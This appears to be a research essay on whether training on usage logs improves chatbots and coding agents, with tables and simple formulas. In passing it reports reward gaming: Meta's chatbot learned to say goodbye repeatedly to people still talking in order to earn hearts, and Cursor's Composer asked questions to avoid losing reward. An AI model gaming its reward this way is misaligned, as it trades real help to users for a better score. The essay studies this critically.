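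The method needs no score, but it still needs an environment that can be reset, because the experimenters must return to each point in the demonstration to try something else. Zhang and colleagues note that most real settings for agents have no standard way to reset.

*Echo*, from Tencent, comes closer to learning from logs alone. It trains a code-completion model, which suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever the programmer has left in the gap as the correct answer. A language model shortens this answer to the part that would have made a sensible suggestion, and other checks remove bad samples. The completion model then learns to produce the answers that remain.

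Dong and colleagues used 50,000 such samples for their main training. Over five months, as they improved how they extracted and selected data, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Outside users accepted 37.6% of suggestions, compared with 25.0% from a model trained without the logs. The share of all code that came from the model rose less, from 36.1% to 40.6%. In a separate test on Python code, suggestions matched reference answers more closely as the training data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 samples.

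This is good evidence that logs can improve a product, and the gain among outside users suggests that the model did more than learn the habits of Tencent's staff. But acceptance partly measures fit, and Dong and colleagues deliberately gave little weight to standard coding benchmarks. They also did not compare the logs with an equal amount of new data from another source. The amount of usage data was modest too. Tencent's product had over 10,000 daily users making an average of 273 requests each, so the 50,000 samples were equal to less than 2% of one day's requests.

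*Echo* needs no environment because code completion is a single step and the programmer supplies the answer. At the shop, the final code shows what a correct repair looks like, but not how an agent should find it or which of the agent's earlier steps were useful. Dong and colleagues leave multi-step agents to future research. They expect it to be hard to work out which of an agent's actions deserve credit for a result that takes days or weeks, and they worry that the code users leave behind may be a quick compromise instead of a good solution.

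### Which uses of logs survive

Logged traces can't be reset, but this hardly affects developers who use them only to find an agent's weaknesses, because these developers build or buy the practice tasks separately.

Imitating logged traces works best when they contain something the model could not have produced, such as a programmer's own correction. Imitation can also give a weaker model a good start, but it is much less promising as a way to improve a leading agent.

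Users' reactions can still provide rewards, as long as the model they used is close to the one in training. Old reactions are far less useful for long tasks, because correcting for the difference between the two models adds too much noise, and the usual ways of reducing that noise pull the new model back towards the old one. A company therefore gains more from a steady supply of new reactions than from a long archive.

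Rebuilding tasks is the most direct way to turn old sessions into new ability, and the original trace can then become useful again. When every new attempt in a group fails, *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one failure with a success that the developer saved earlier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the start of a known solution and adjusts how much it reveals to make the problem easier or harder. A developer could try both methods with the shop's successful repair, once it had an environment for running the other attempts.

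How much usage this requires depends on what share of sessions become tasks. At the rate Lu and colleagues achieved, 5,000 tasks would take about 120,000 sessions. At the 0.97% rate Wu and colleagues achieved for *SWE-Together*, they would take over 500,000. A popular coding agent could easily supply either number, unlike a new one, but a rival could buy 5,000 tasks for about $25 million at the mid-2026 price of $5,000 each. If the purchased tasks teach the same skills, the sessions are worth at most roughly that much as raw material for coding environments.

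## What training on chatbot conversation logs has achieved

Most published experiments with usage data involve chatbots. Large public collections of chatbot conversations exist, and they are easier to reuse than ag sessions. A chatbot's reply usually changes nothing outside the conversation, so a developer can have a new model answer an old message without restoring any software to its earlier state.

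### From research chatbots to public collections

Researchers tested chatbots on live users long before ChatGPT. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes one that talked to users of Amazon's Alexa, who rated the conversations. An early comparison of six versions collected over a thousand ratings. The clear winner had learned through simulated conversations, and two of the versions it beat used off-policy training.

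In 2019, Braden Hancock and colleagues built a chatbot that kept learning after its release. It added an exchange to its training data if the user seemed satisfied and otherwise asked for feedback, according to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers now rely mainly on two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from anonymous models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, consider WildChat closer to everyday use. Chatbot Arena's visitors come to test the models, and their requests tend to be shorter and odder.

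### What users reveal in their replies

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests, which users may have made because they were satisfied with the reply or because they had given up on the previous request.

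Feedback is more common in long conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) reports that after the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages repeated the same request and added some feedback.

Even a clear complaint can be hard to interpret. A user who asks for labels on a chart's axis may be pointing out a mistake or adding a new requirement. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, had a language model split messages from WildFB, a collection derived from WildChat, into separate points and sort them. Only 19% of the points concerned something any correct answer would have needed, while 43% were refinements specific to that request and 38% gave no reliable guidance. A model trained equally on all the points would learn many of these refinements as general rules.

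The software that looks for feedback also makes mistakes. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Users can also reward bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for complying with harmful requests, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining about correct refusals. Even rare cases like these can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues used WildFB's 186,000 examples to train a reward model, which predicts how good a reply is and can grade another model's replies. They first corrected about 572 labels where users had objected to a proper refusal. Without that correction, the smaller version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal in 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with it.

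Despite the noise, training on the logs produced a useful grader. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a test designed to catch graders that favour style over accuracy, compared with 54.0% for a conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters. On an older, more general test, the conventional model scored 95.1% and the grader 86.0%.

Peng and colleagues also found that reward models improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a chatbot on conversations from 1,268 people instead of 10. A developer with many users therefore gets more varied data as well as more of it, though even a small service can attract 1,268 people.

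### Whether the reactions add anything to the requests

A conversation log contains both what people asked for and how they reacted to the replies. To measure how much the reactions contribute, an experimenter has to train another model on similar requests without the reactions.

Liu and colleagues did this with two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. For each version, they took 20,000 conversations, had the stronger GPT-4o-mini write new replies, and trained the model to imitate them. In some versions GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint about the original reply, and in others it saw only the request. GPT-4 then scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench, which comes from the same source as WildChat. These are the results for WildChat conversations:

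| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints, which GPT-4o-mini did not see | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, which GPT-4o-mini saw | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

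Using the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions. On the hard ones, it gave the lowest scores of the three trained versions, and Vicuna ended up below its original score. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely, and WildBench's requests are mostly clear.

Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and random conversations worked just as well for this. A leading developer has no stronger model to imitate. Liu and colleagues also tried training without a stronger model, by raising the probability of replies that users liked and lowering the probability of replies they disliked. This lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 24.3 with WildChat data and 21.3 with LMSYS data.

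Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B revise its own replies, so they didn't need a stronger model. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another, with the revision as the preferred reply. OpenAI's o3 model judged, from each user's history, whether that user would prefer the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. The win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% when Llama used users' feedback to revise its replies, and to 46.3% when it revised them without the feedback. By this measure, the feedback contributed about 6 of the 20 percentage points gained.

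User feedback added almost nothing on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general requests with no particular user in mind. The win rate, adjusted for reply length, rose from 20.9% to 35.2% with the feedback and to 34.7% without it.

A second method used each person's past conversations to write a short description of their preferences, then used a reward model to choose replies that fit the description. This raised the win rate for personal fit from 38.2% to 61.0%, or to 52.7% when the reward model ignored the description. The two versions were nearly equal again on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 77.9% and 77.0%, so the users' histories mainly helped the model suit those users.

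The experiment may understate the value of feedback, because Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama but kept the users' original messages. A user might therefore complain about a fault that the new reply does not have. Removing poor examples with a reward model raised the gain in the user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4, and these mismatches may partly explain why filtering mattered so much.

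### Learning from a follow-up message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a model to learn from a user's next message without a score, a rewritten answer or a second attempt. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user objects that they asked for only YES or NO.

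The same model then processes the request again, this time with the objection included. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the method compares how likely the model is to produce each token of the original answer with and without the objection:

*Aᵢ* = log [*π*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*, earlier tokens)]

Here *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *o* is the user's follow-up, *yᵢ* is a token in the answer and *π* gives the model's probabilities. Suppose the user's objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.8 to 0.1. "YES" then gets an advantage of +0.41 and the comma gets −2.08. Training then raises the probability of "YES" and lowers that of the comma, so the model is more likely to stop after one word next time.

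GRPO can't learn from a single logged attempt, but this method can, because it gives each token in the attempt a separate advantage. Most irrelevant messages also have little effect on training. If a user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the second request barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email. However, because the model acts as its own teacher, it learns nothing useful from a complaint that it can't use to find a better answer.

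Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on every test, though modestly. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, the same model scored 50.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.5% on IFEval.

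Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate the old replies worked much worse, cutting its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. The score fell partly because some of the replies came from GPT-3.5, an older model that is weaker on many of these tests.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to prefer their own new replies to old ones that real users had disliked. Training with about 4,000 disliked replies raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.1 and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.4. Using all 11,000 made little further difference, with scores of 51.7 and 58.3.

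The same experiments also came closest to a comparison with synthetic data. They applied the method to UltraFeedback, a collection of replies written by AI models and scored by GPT-4. With this data, the smaller model scored 50.9 on WildBench and the larger one 59.3, so the real logs did slightly better in one case and slightly worse in the other. On AlpacaEval, the real logs had a clear advantage with the smaller model, which won 46.6% of comparisons when trained on them and 41.0% when trained on UltraFeedback. However, the UltraFeedback runs were meant to check that the method worked on standard data, and they did not compare equal amounts of real and synthetic feedback.

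The scoring is also a weakness, because AI judges can favour long answers. Training on 4,000 real complaints raised the 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate by 12.1 points, but by only 1.8 points after adjusting for answer length.

### Gains in reasoning

The clearest improvement in reasoning came from simulated rather than real users. Jin and colleagues could find no public collection of conversations in which people work through difficult reasoning problems with a chatbot, so they created 10,000 conversations about mathematics. The simulated user told the model which step seemed wrong but not how to correct it. Training the model on its revised solutions raised its average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning from 26.5% to 31.8%.

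The simulated users could find the mistakes because people had already marked each step of the solutions as right or wrong. Real users who ask a chatbot to solve an equation often can't tell which step went wrong, so the experiment is closer to training on paid annotation than on usage logs.

Training on real conversations had smaller and less consistent effects. In experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the larger Qwen3 model's score rose from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 14.0% to 15.5% on a set of hard prompts, many of them about mathematics and coding. The smaller model's score on the hard prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Training the larger model on random WildChat conversations also lowered its score on the hard prompts slightly, from 14.0% to 13.4%.

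Li and colleagues trained the default behaviour of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model only on corrections that any good answer would need. They trained a separate component to learn when to apply optional refinements, and did not use the rest of the feedback. The model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 65.9% to 69.7%, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.1 points. Li and colleagues think MMLU-Pro did not improve partly because the logs contain few tasks that combine specialist knowledge with reasoning.

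Peng and colleagues, however, used their reward model to train another model with DPO and report significant improvements in mathematics, instruction following and creative writing. Even when users' reactions are too noisy to train a chatbot directly, they might therefore help a grader recognise correct answers.

### How simulated users flatter the results

Two of the methods look stronger with simulated users than with real ones. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, ran their main tests on MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a user simulator comments on each answer. So did Li and colleagues, who found relevant, specific and actionable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. The gap remained when they compared similar kinds of tasks.

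Even with simulated feedback, standard training methods could lower a model's score. On tasks with long inputs and short outputs, Wang, Su and colleagues' method raised the score of Microsoft's phi-4 model from 46.5 to 52.6. Training on the same data with direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered it to 32.6, and supervised fine-tuning to 39.0.

The method checks how surprising the feedback is. It turns users' comments into rules, such as avoiding technical language, and compares them with the rules the model would have predicted. If the two sets are close, it trains the model to answer accordingly. If they are far apart, it usually trains only a critic that suggests changes to a draft. Surprising feedback might be valuable knowledge or nonsense, and the model cannot distinguish them by itself, which Wang, Su and colleagues call the "signal-or-noise dilemma". This is a serious problem for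 the idea that logs can make a leading model more capable, because the feedback it could learn most from is also the hardest for it to check.

The studies also differ in how they scored the results and what they compared them with:

| Study | Source of feedback | Scoring | Closest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Real users | GPT-4 | Random conversations with new replies from the same stronger model |
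| Jin and colleagues | Real messages after replaced replies; simulated users for mathematics | AI judges and a ten-person study; accuracy for reasoning | Rewriting without the feedback |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Real users; simulated users for personalisation | AI judges and tests with checkable answers | Random conversations from WildChat |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Real users | AI judges | AI-scored replies, in an unmatched comparison |
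| Wang, Su and colleagues | Mostly simulated users, with a smaller test on WildFB | Benchmark scores; a reward model for WildFB | Other training methods on the same data |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated and real users, in separate tests | Benchmark scores, AI judges and a reward model | Other training methods on the same data |

Li and colleagues, and Wang, Su and colleagues, both scored their WildFB tests with Peng and colleagues' reward model. That model was trained on the same collection, so a high score mainly means that the answer resembles ones that WildChat users liked. None of the six studies compared real conversations with an equal amount of newly generated synthetic ones while keeping everything else the same.

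### When pleasing users makes answers worse

The best evidence from a large commercial service comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on a reward model's predictions of whether users would add a heart to its replies. Meta AI's users do this for about 0.1% of messages. The reward model learned from a million examples, including 100,000 replies with hearts, so at that rate Meta would need about 100 million replies to collect enough hearts. A small developer could not easily collect that many replies.

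Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each. Giving heart reactions a small weight in training increased them by 9.7% but lowered the chatbot's helpfulness, as scored by another reward model, by 4%. A larger weight increased hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies, but lowered helpfulness by 16%.

The chatbot had become more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual conversation. Users often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say it more often. In the version with the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking.

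Hearts were more reliable for predicting users' reactions. Across ten earlier updates to the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. Meta can therefore use its logs to reject an update that people would dislike, without training the chatbot to seek their approval.

### What carries over to agents

These studies provide little evidence about multi-step agents. WildChat and LMSYS contain conversations, not records of an agent editing files or using a database, and WildChat conversations average only 2.54 turns. Apart from Meta's, the models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model might understand complaints better, as Kleine Buening and colleagues' results suggest, but it would also have less to learn from complaints about GPT-3.5. Companies with current products have more recent logs, and the public experiments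 don't measure how much those would help.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied agents directly, though with simulated users and very small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each agent attempted 30 tasks a day and trained at night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that saw only the request and the user's reaction.

On the shopping site WebShop, the simulated user knew whether the agent had bought the right product. An early judge mistook polite resignation for approval, and performance collapsed in three of five runs. A later judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five agents trained with it performed similarly to agents trained on the true outcomes. Their performance then declined, apparently because the judge accepted too few attempts, although those it accepted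 were still mostly sound.

On τ²-bench, the simulated customer could see the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to change. The judge identified the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The same could happen at the online shop if the bookkeeper thanked an agent for correcting the accounts without noticing that it had missed three orders. Programmers can often judge an agent's work better because they can run the code.

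## What training on live use of coding agents has achieved

In March 2026, Cursor reported results from training its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions during real work. The improvement is modest. In other publications, Cursor attributes most of Composer's gains in ability to training that does not involve live users.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, and then extended it to Composer. According to Jackson and colleagues, each five-hour round of training uses billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then checks the new version for serious regressions on tests that include its internal benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if the results are good.

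Short rounds keep the data almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls live training "pretty inefficient", partly because the chips spend a long time idle. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied some of the infrastructure, adds that live training yields only one attempt at each request. A bad live attempt also spoils somebody's work, rather than just wasting computing time as it would in simulation.

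The method therefore needs a lot of users. If an average session contains 200,000 tokens, collecting two billion tokens every five hours would take 10,000 sessions each time, or 48,000 a day. A new company could not run this loop at Cursor's pace. Whether that gives Cursor an important advantage depends on how much the loop improves the agent.

### What the live tests measured

Cursor reported that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, which gave different versions of the product to different users, kept edits rose 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell 3.13%, and latency fell 10.3%. The test ran behind Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

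Jackson and colleagues do not give the original rates or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Suppose users had kept 60% of edits, close to the 59% of agent-written code that survived in the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected. With a relative increase of 2.28%, users would keep about 14 more edits per thousand. With an increase of 2.28 percentage points, they would keep about 23 more.

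They also give no margin of error. With a 60% starting rate, a test would need about 10,000 independent edits in each group for the smaller difference to reach two standard errors, and more in practice because one person's edits tend to resemble each other. Cursor has enough traffic to collect that many quickly, so chance is probably not the main problem with the result.

A bigger problem is that the share of edits users keep can rise without any improvement in the code. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, and users keep 70% of the 800 routine ones and 20% of the 200 risky ones, or 60% overall. If the agent replaces 33 of the risky edits with questions, the overall rate rises to about 61.4%, which accounts for all of the relative improvement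 in the example. Jackson and colleagues noticed the behaviour and corrected the reward, so there is no reason to think it explains their result, but ruling it out would require knowing how many tasks each version completed.

Faster replies may themselves have prevented some complaints. Cursor reported no comparison of benchmark scores from before and after live training, although it runs each new version through its benchmarks before release. It also reported no test of whether the agent had become better at tasks lasting several hours. Nor did it compare live training with using the same computing power on more simulated tasks, which would be the closest measure of live training's marginal value.

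GitHub built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-written code samples, then began training on Microsoft employees' sessions. GitHub reports "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages" but does not say by how much, in which languages, or what else changed in the models. Tencent's results for its code-completion model are more informative because they include the starting rate and a comparison with a model trained without usage logs.

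GitHub's result, like DeepSeek's use of employees' sessions, suggests that a company can benefit from usage data without many customers. However, GitHub expects data from a wider range of users to help with more kinds of work.

### Where Composer's ability came from

Composer was a strong coding agent before Cursor reported training it on users' live reactions. In *Building Cursor Composer*, Robinson (2025) says the first version began RL at about the level of the best open model and rose to slightly below the best models available as Cursor added computing power. This RL took place in simulated Cursor sessions.

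Users influenced that version through feedback, though Cursor did not train it on customers' reactions. Users liked the speed of an early prototype but told Cursor it was not clever enough for daily work. Cursor then built a benchmark from its own engineers' work and improved the model until those engineers wanted to use it every day.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares the first three main versions of Composer with Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model on which Cursor built Composer 2. Cursor ran all the models in its own agent software. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, reported the figures in brackets.

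| Model | Main training by Cursor | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1 | RL in simulated sessions | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 20 times as much RL | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | Further pretraining of Kimi K2.5, then large-scale RL | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

The description of Composer 1.5 comes from Cursor's announcement of its partnership with SpaceX. Cursor also said there that each increase in computing power had made the models meaningfully more capable and that a shortage of computing power was holding them back. It did not mention a shortage of user feedback.

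Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, 14.4 higher on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. Some of this improvement reflects practice with Cursor's tools. Compared with the scores that Moonshot reported for Kimi, Composer 2 is only 0.7 points ahead on SWE-bench Multilingual, but it is still 10.9 points ahead on Terminal-Bench, which is harder to explain by familiarity with the tools. The largest gain was on CursorBench, which is drawn from Cursor's own engineers' sessions and so probably rewards fit to Cursor more than the public tests do.

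According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor also gave three versions of a smaller model different amounts of further pretraining, followed by the same RL. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining earned higher rewards in RL. A similar experiment that varied the amount of live feedback would show what the feedback adds.

Cassano confirms that Cursor also trains on live reactions, but thinks this cannot replace the earlier stages. Simulated training teaches the model to reason and use tools. People would not use a model without those skills, so Cursor would have no reactions to learn from. Dzhulgakov calls live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano hopes that it will one day contribute a great deal.

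The simulated tasks do not depend on a large user base either. Cassano says Cursor buys no environments from outside suppliers, because public projects on GitHub provide plenty of working code and a model can install the software each one needs. A rival could use the same projects, although it would need to be able to start 100,000 virtual machines at once, as Cursor can.

Usage data may still have contributed to these stages. Cursor chose its RL tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product. When the interviewer suggested that Cursor's position gave it enough code to train at almost the scale of pretraining, Cassano agreed. The public evidence is therefore enough to roughly separate live rewards from the rest of Composer's training, but not to determine how much of the rest came from customers.

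Cursor's next model improved with more synthetic tasks. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), the model has the same Kimi base as before but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests. At the shop, an agent might delete the discount system and leave its tests in place. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, with each model running in its own developer's software. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 a task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus.

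### Trillions of tokens of Cursor data

Cursor then used its data on a much larger scale in training Grok 4.5, which it released in July 2026 with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering both existing software and developers' interactions with agents. DeepSeek pretrained its model on 45 trillion tokens, so even two or three trillion would be a substantial addition.

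Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks in the developers' own chart, though they did not claim to have overtaken their competitors' largest models. Grok 4.5 is the best public example of usage data going into a leading agent, but it provides little evidence of how much that data added. The model was larger than Composer 2.5 and was trained on a broader mixture of data, including research papers and scientific problems. Cursor and SpaceXAI did not publish results for a version trained without the Cursor data. Some of the benefit could also have come from the code itself, which would be useful even without a record of how people worked on it.

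The developers still needed artificial environments despite having all this data. Engineers specified difficult problems and ways to check the answers, then large groups of agents built and tested the environments. Cursor estimates that some would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. The developers wanted problems that even leading models failed, and few user sessions are likely to provide both such a problem and a reliable way to grade the answer.

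CursorBench could not show how much Grok 4.5 had improved, because the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code. Cursor left the benchmark out of its results and removed the copy from the data for later models.

Grok 4.6, released in August, was trained with the same mixture of inputs. SpaceXAI's model card states that the model received additional training on anonymised records of work in Cursor to improve its coding. The company's announcement adds that Grok 4.5 rewrote the worked examples for fine-tuning, and that the new model then practised on a wide range of agent tasks, including web development and computer-aided design. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* reports that the model matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of nine benchmarks, but it is impossible to tell from the finished model's score which input was responsible.

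Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* emphasises the model's larger base and longer RL run on problems that take many hours. Its score on the programming test DeepSWE rose from 65.2% to 71.0% at the same effort setting. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work lasting several hours, the score rose from 20.3% to 37.6%, though Grok 4.7 used a higher effort setting. These gains in long-horizon ability are much clearer than any in the live test of Composer 1.5. Both models came from a company with access to Cursor's data, so the larger base and longer RL run probably explain more of the difference between them than access to that data does.

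SpaceX later brought the two products under one name by rebranding Cursor as Grok Build in December (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*).

### Feedback on longer tasks

Rewards from live use are well suited to short edits, because when an agent changes one function and the programmer undoes the change, it is fairly obvious what the programmer objected to. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

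Suppose instead that the agent spends five hours rebuilding the shop's checkout system, and the programmer rejects the result. The agent may have designed the database poorly in the first ten minutes and then taken hundreds of sensible steps. Researchers use the term credit assignment for working out which steps training should discourage. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that this becomes harder as tasks get longer.

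Longer tasks also slow the training loop. Cursor has been shortening its rounds to make training more stable, but Cassano expects to lengthen them again so that agents can finish longer jobs. Each user will then give feedback less often, and the chips may sit idle even longer if Cursor uses only data from the current model.

Jackson and colleagues expect verdicts on finished software to be "crisper" than verdicts on individual edits. A programmer may keep a bad edit for an hour before noticing the fault, but can run a finished checkout system and see whether customers can pay.

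A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that an agent can choose between two actions, and that about half of all attempts succeed. The number of verdicts needed for each action, before the difference between them reaches two standard errors, is roughly

*n* = 2 / [*d* × (2*q* − 1)]²

Here *d* is how much the choice changes the chance of success, and *q* is the probability that the user's verdict is correct. In a short edit, the choice might change the chance of success by 20 percentage points. If users judge correctly 75% of the time, the developer needs about 200 verdicts for each action. In a five-hour task, one choice among hundreds might change the chance of success by only 2 points. Even if users judge correctly 95% of the time, the developer then needs about 6,200 verdicts, or 31 times as many. If they were still correct only 75% of the time, it would need 20,000.

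Clearer feedback can therefore recover a good part of the loss, but in this example it does not make up for how little each step affects the result. Some early decisions in a long task change the result by far more than 2 points, and agents could learn those much faster from live feedback.

Cursor has developed a way to give feedback on specific points in an attempt, alongside the usual reward for the whole attempt. Like the chatbot method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, it uses the model as its own teacher. For example, when Composer 2.5 tried to use a tool that did not exist, the developers inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point. Cursor used these hints to correct tool use, coding style and communication.

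Users could in principle supply such hints. If the programmer explained that the new checkout failed because of its database design, the agent's developer could attach that explanation to the step where the agent chose the design. The agent could learn more from the explanation than from a rejected commit, but only if the programmer had found the cause.

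## Whether real use is needed to cover rare situations

Suppose the shop's agent can now repair a doubled discount in any ordinary checkout. It may still fail to fix a bug that appears when a customer pays partly by gift card, switches currency and then reloads the page. Hardly any shop will report that exact bug, but many other bugs are just as rare, and together they take up much of a programmer's time. They are the long tail of the work, as rare events on the road are for a self-driving car.

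The coverage argument for usage data is that designers cannot list rare situations nobody has told them about, and agents tend to fail in situations they have not practised. If only wide use reveals the missing situations, the developer with the most users will find the most of them.

Davidson's essay for Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, and this argument concerns only coverage. Most usage logs add quantity because most users ask for common things, while coverage comes from the few sessions that contain something new.

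### How coverage grows with use

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed the simplest possible learner, which memorises every case it sees and fails on every other. If situation *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all use, the chance that it has not appeared in *N* sessions is (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ. The share of use that is still unseen is therefore, on average,

*U*(*N*) = *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)ᴺ + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)ᴺ + …

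If work consisted of 1,000 equally common situations, 10,000 sessions would leave only about 0.005% of use unseen, and a small developer would soon know everything the market leader knew. But the frequencies of many things, including words in ordinary text, follow a power law. The *r*-th most common situation then has a frequency proportional to *r*^(−*s*), with *s* above 1. After *N* sessions, an agent has probably met the situations with frequencies above 1/*N*, which are roughly the *N*^(1/*s*) most common ones. Adding up the frequencies of all the rest gives an unseen share that falls roughly as

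*N*^(−(*s* − 1)/*s*)

With *s* = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so ten times as many sessions reduce the unseen share by a factor of about 2.2. With *s* = 2, the exponent is −1/2 and the factor is about 3.2.

| Sessions | Share of use still unseen, *s* = 1.5 | Share of use still unseen, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 0.22% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 0.07% |
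| 10 million | 0.44% | 0.02% |

Larger logs therefore keep adding coverage, but each extra session adds less. With *s* = 1.5, adding 9,000 sessions to a log of 1,000 covers another five percentage points of use. Adding 9 million sessions to a log of 1 million covers another half a point, so each extra session adds about a ten-thousandth as much.

A difference of half a percentage point could still matter to someone who leaves an agent to work alone. Over 100 unrelated tasks, the chance that the agent meets an unfamiliar situation is about 61% when 0.94% of use is unseen, and 36% when 0.44% is. This is the best case for the value of a market leader's millions of extra sessions, and it assumes the agent fails in every new situation.

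The values of *s* here are only illustrations. The public collections of agent sessions would be a poor basis for measuring *s*, because each covers a narrow group of users or agents. The result would also depend on what counts as a separate situation. The tail is much longer if a gift card and a store voucher count as different situations than if they count as the same one.

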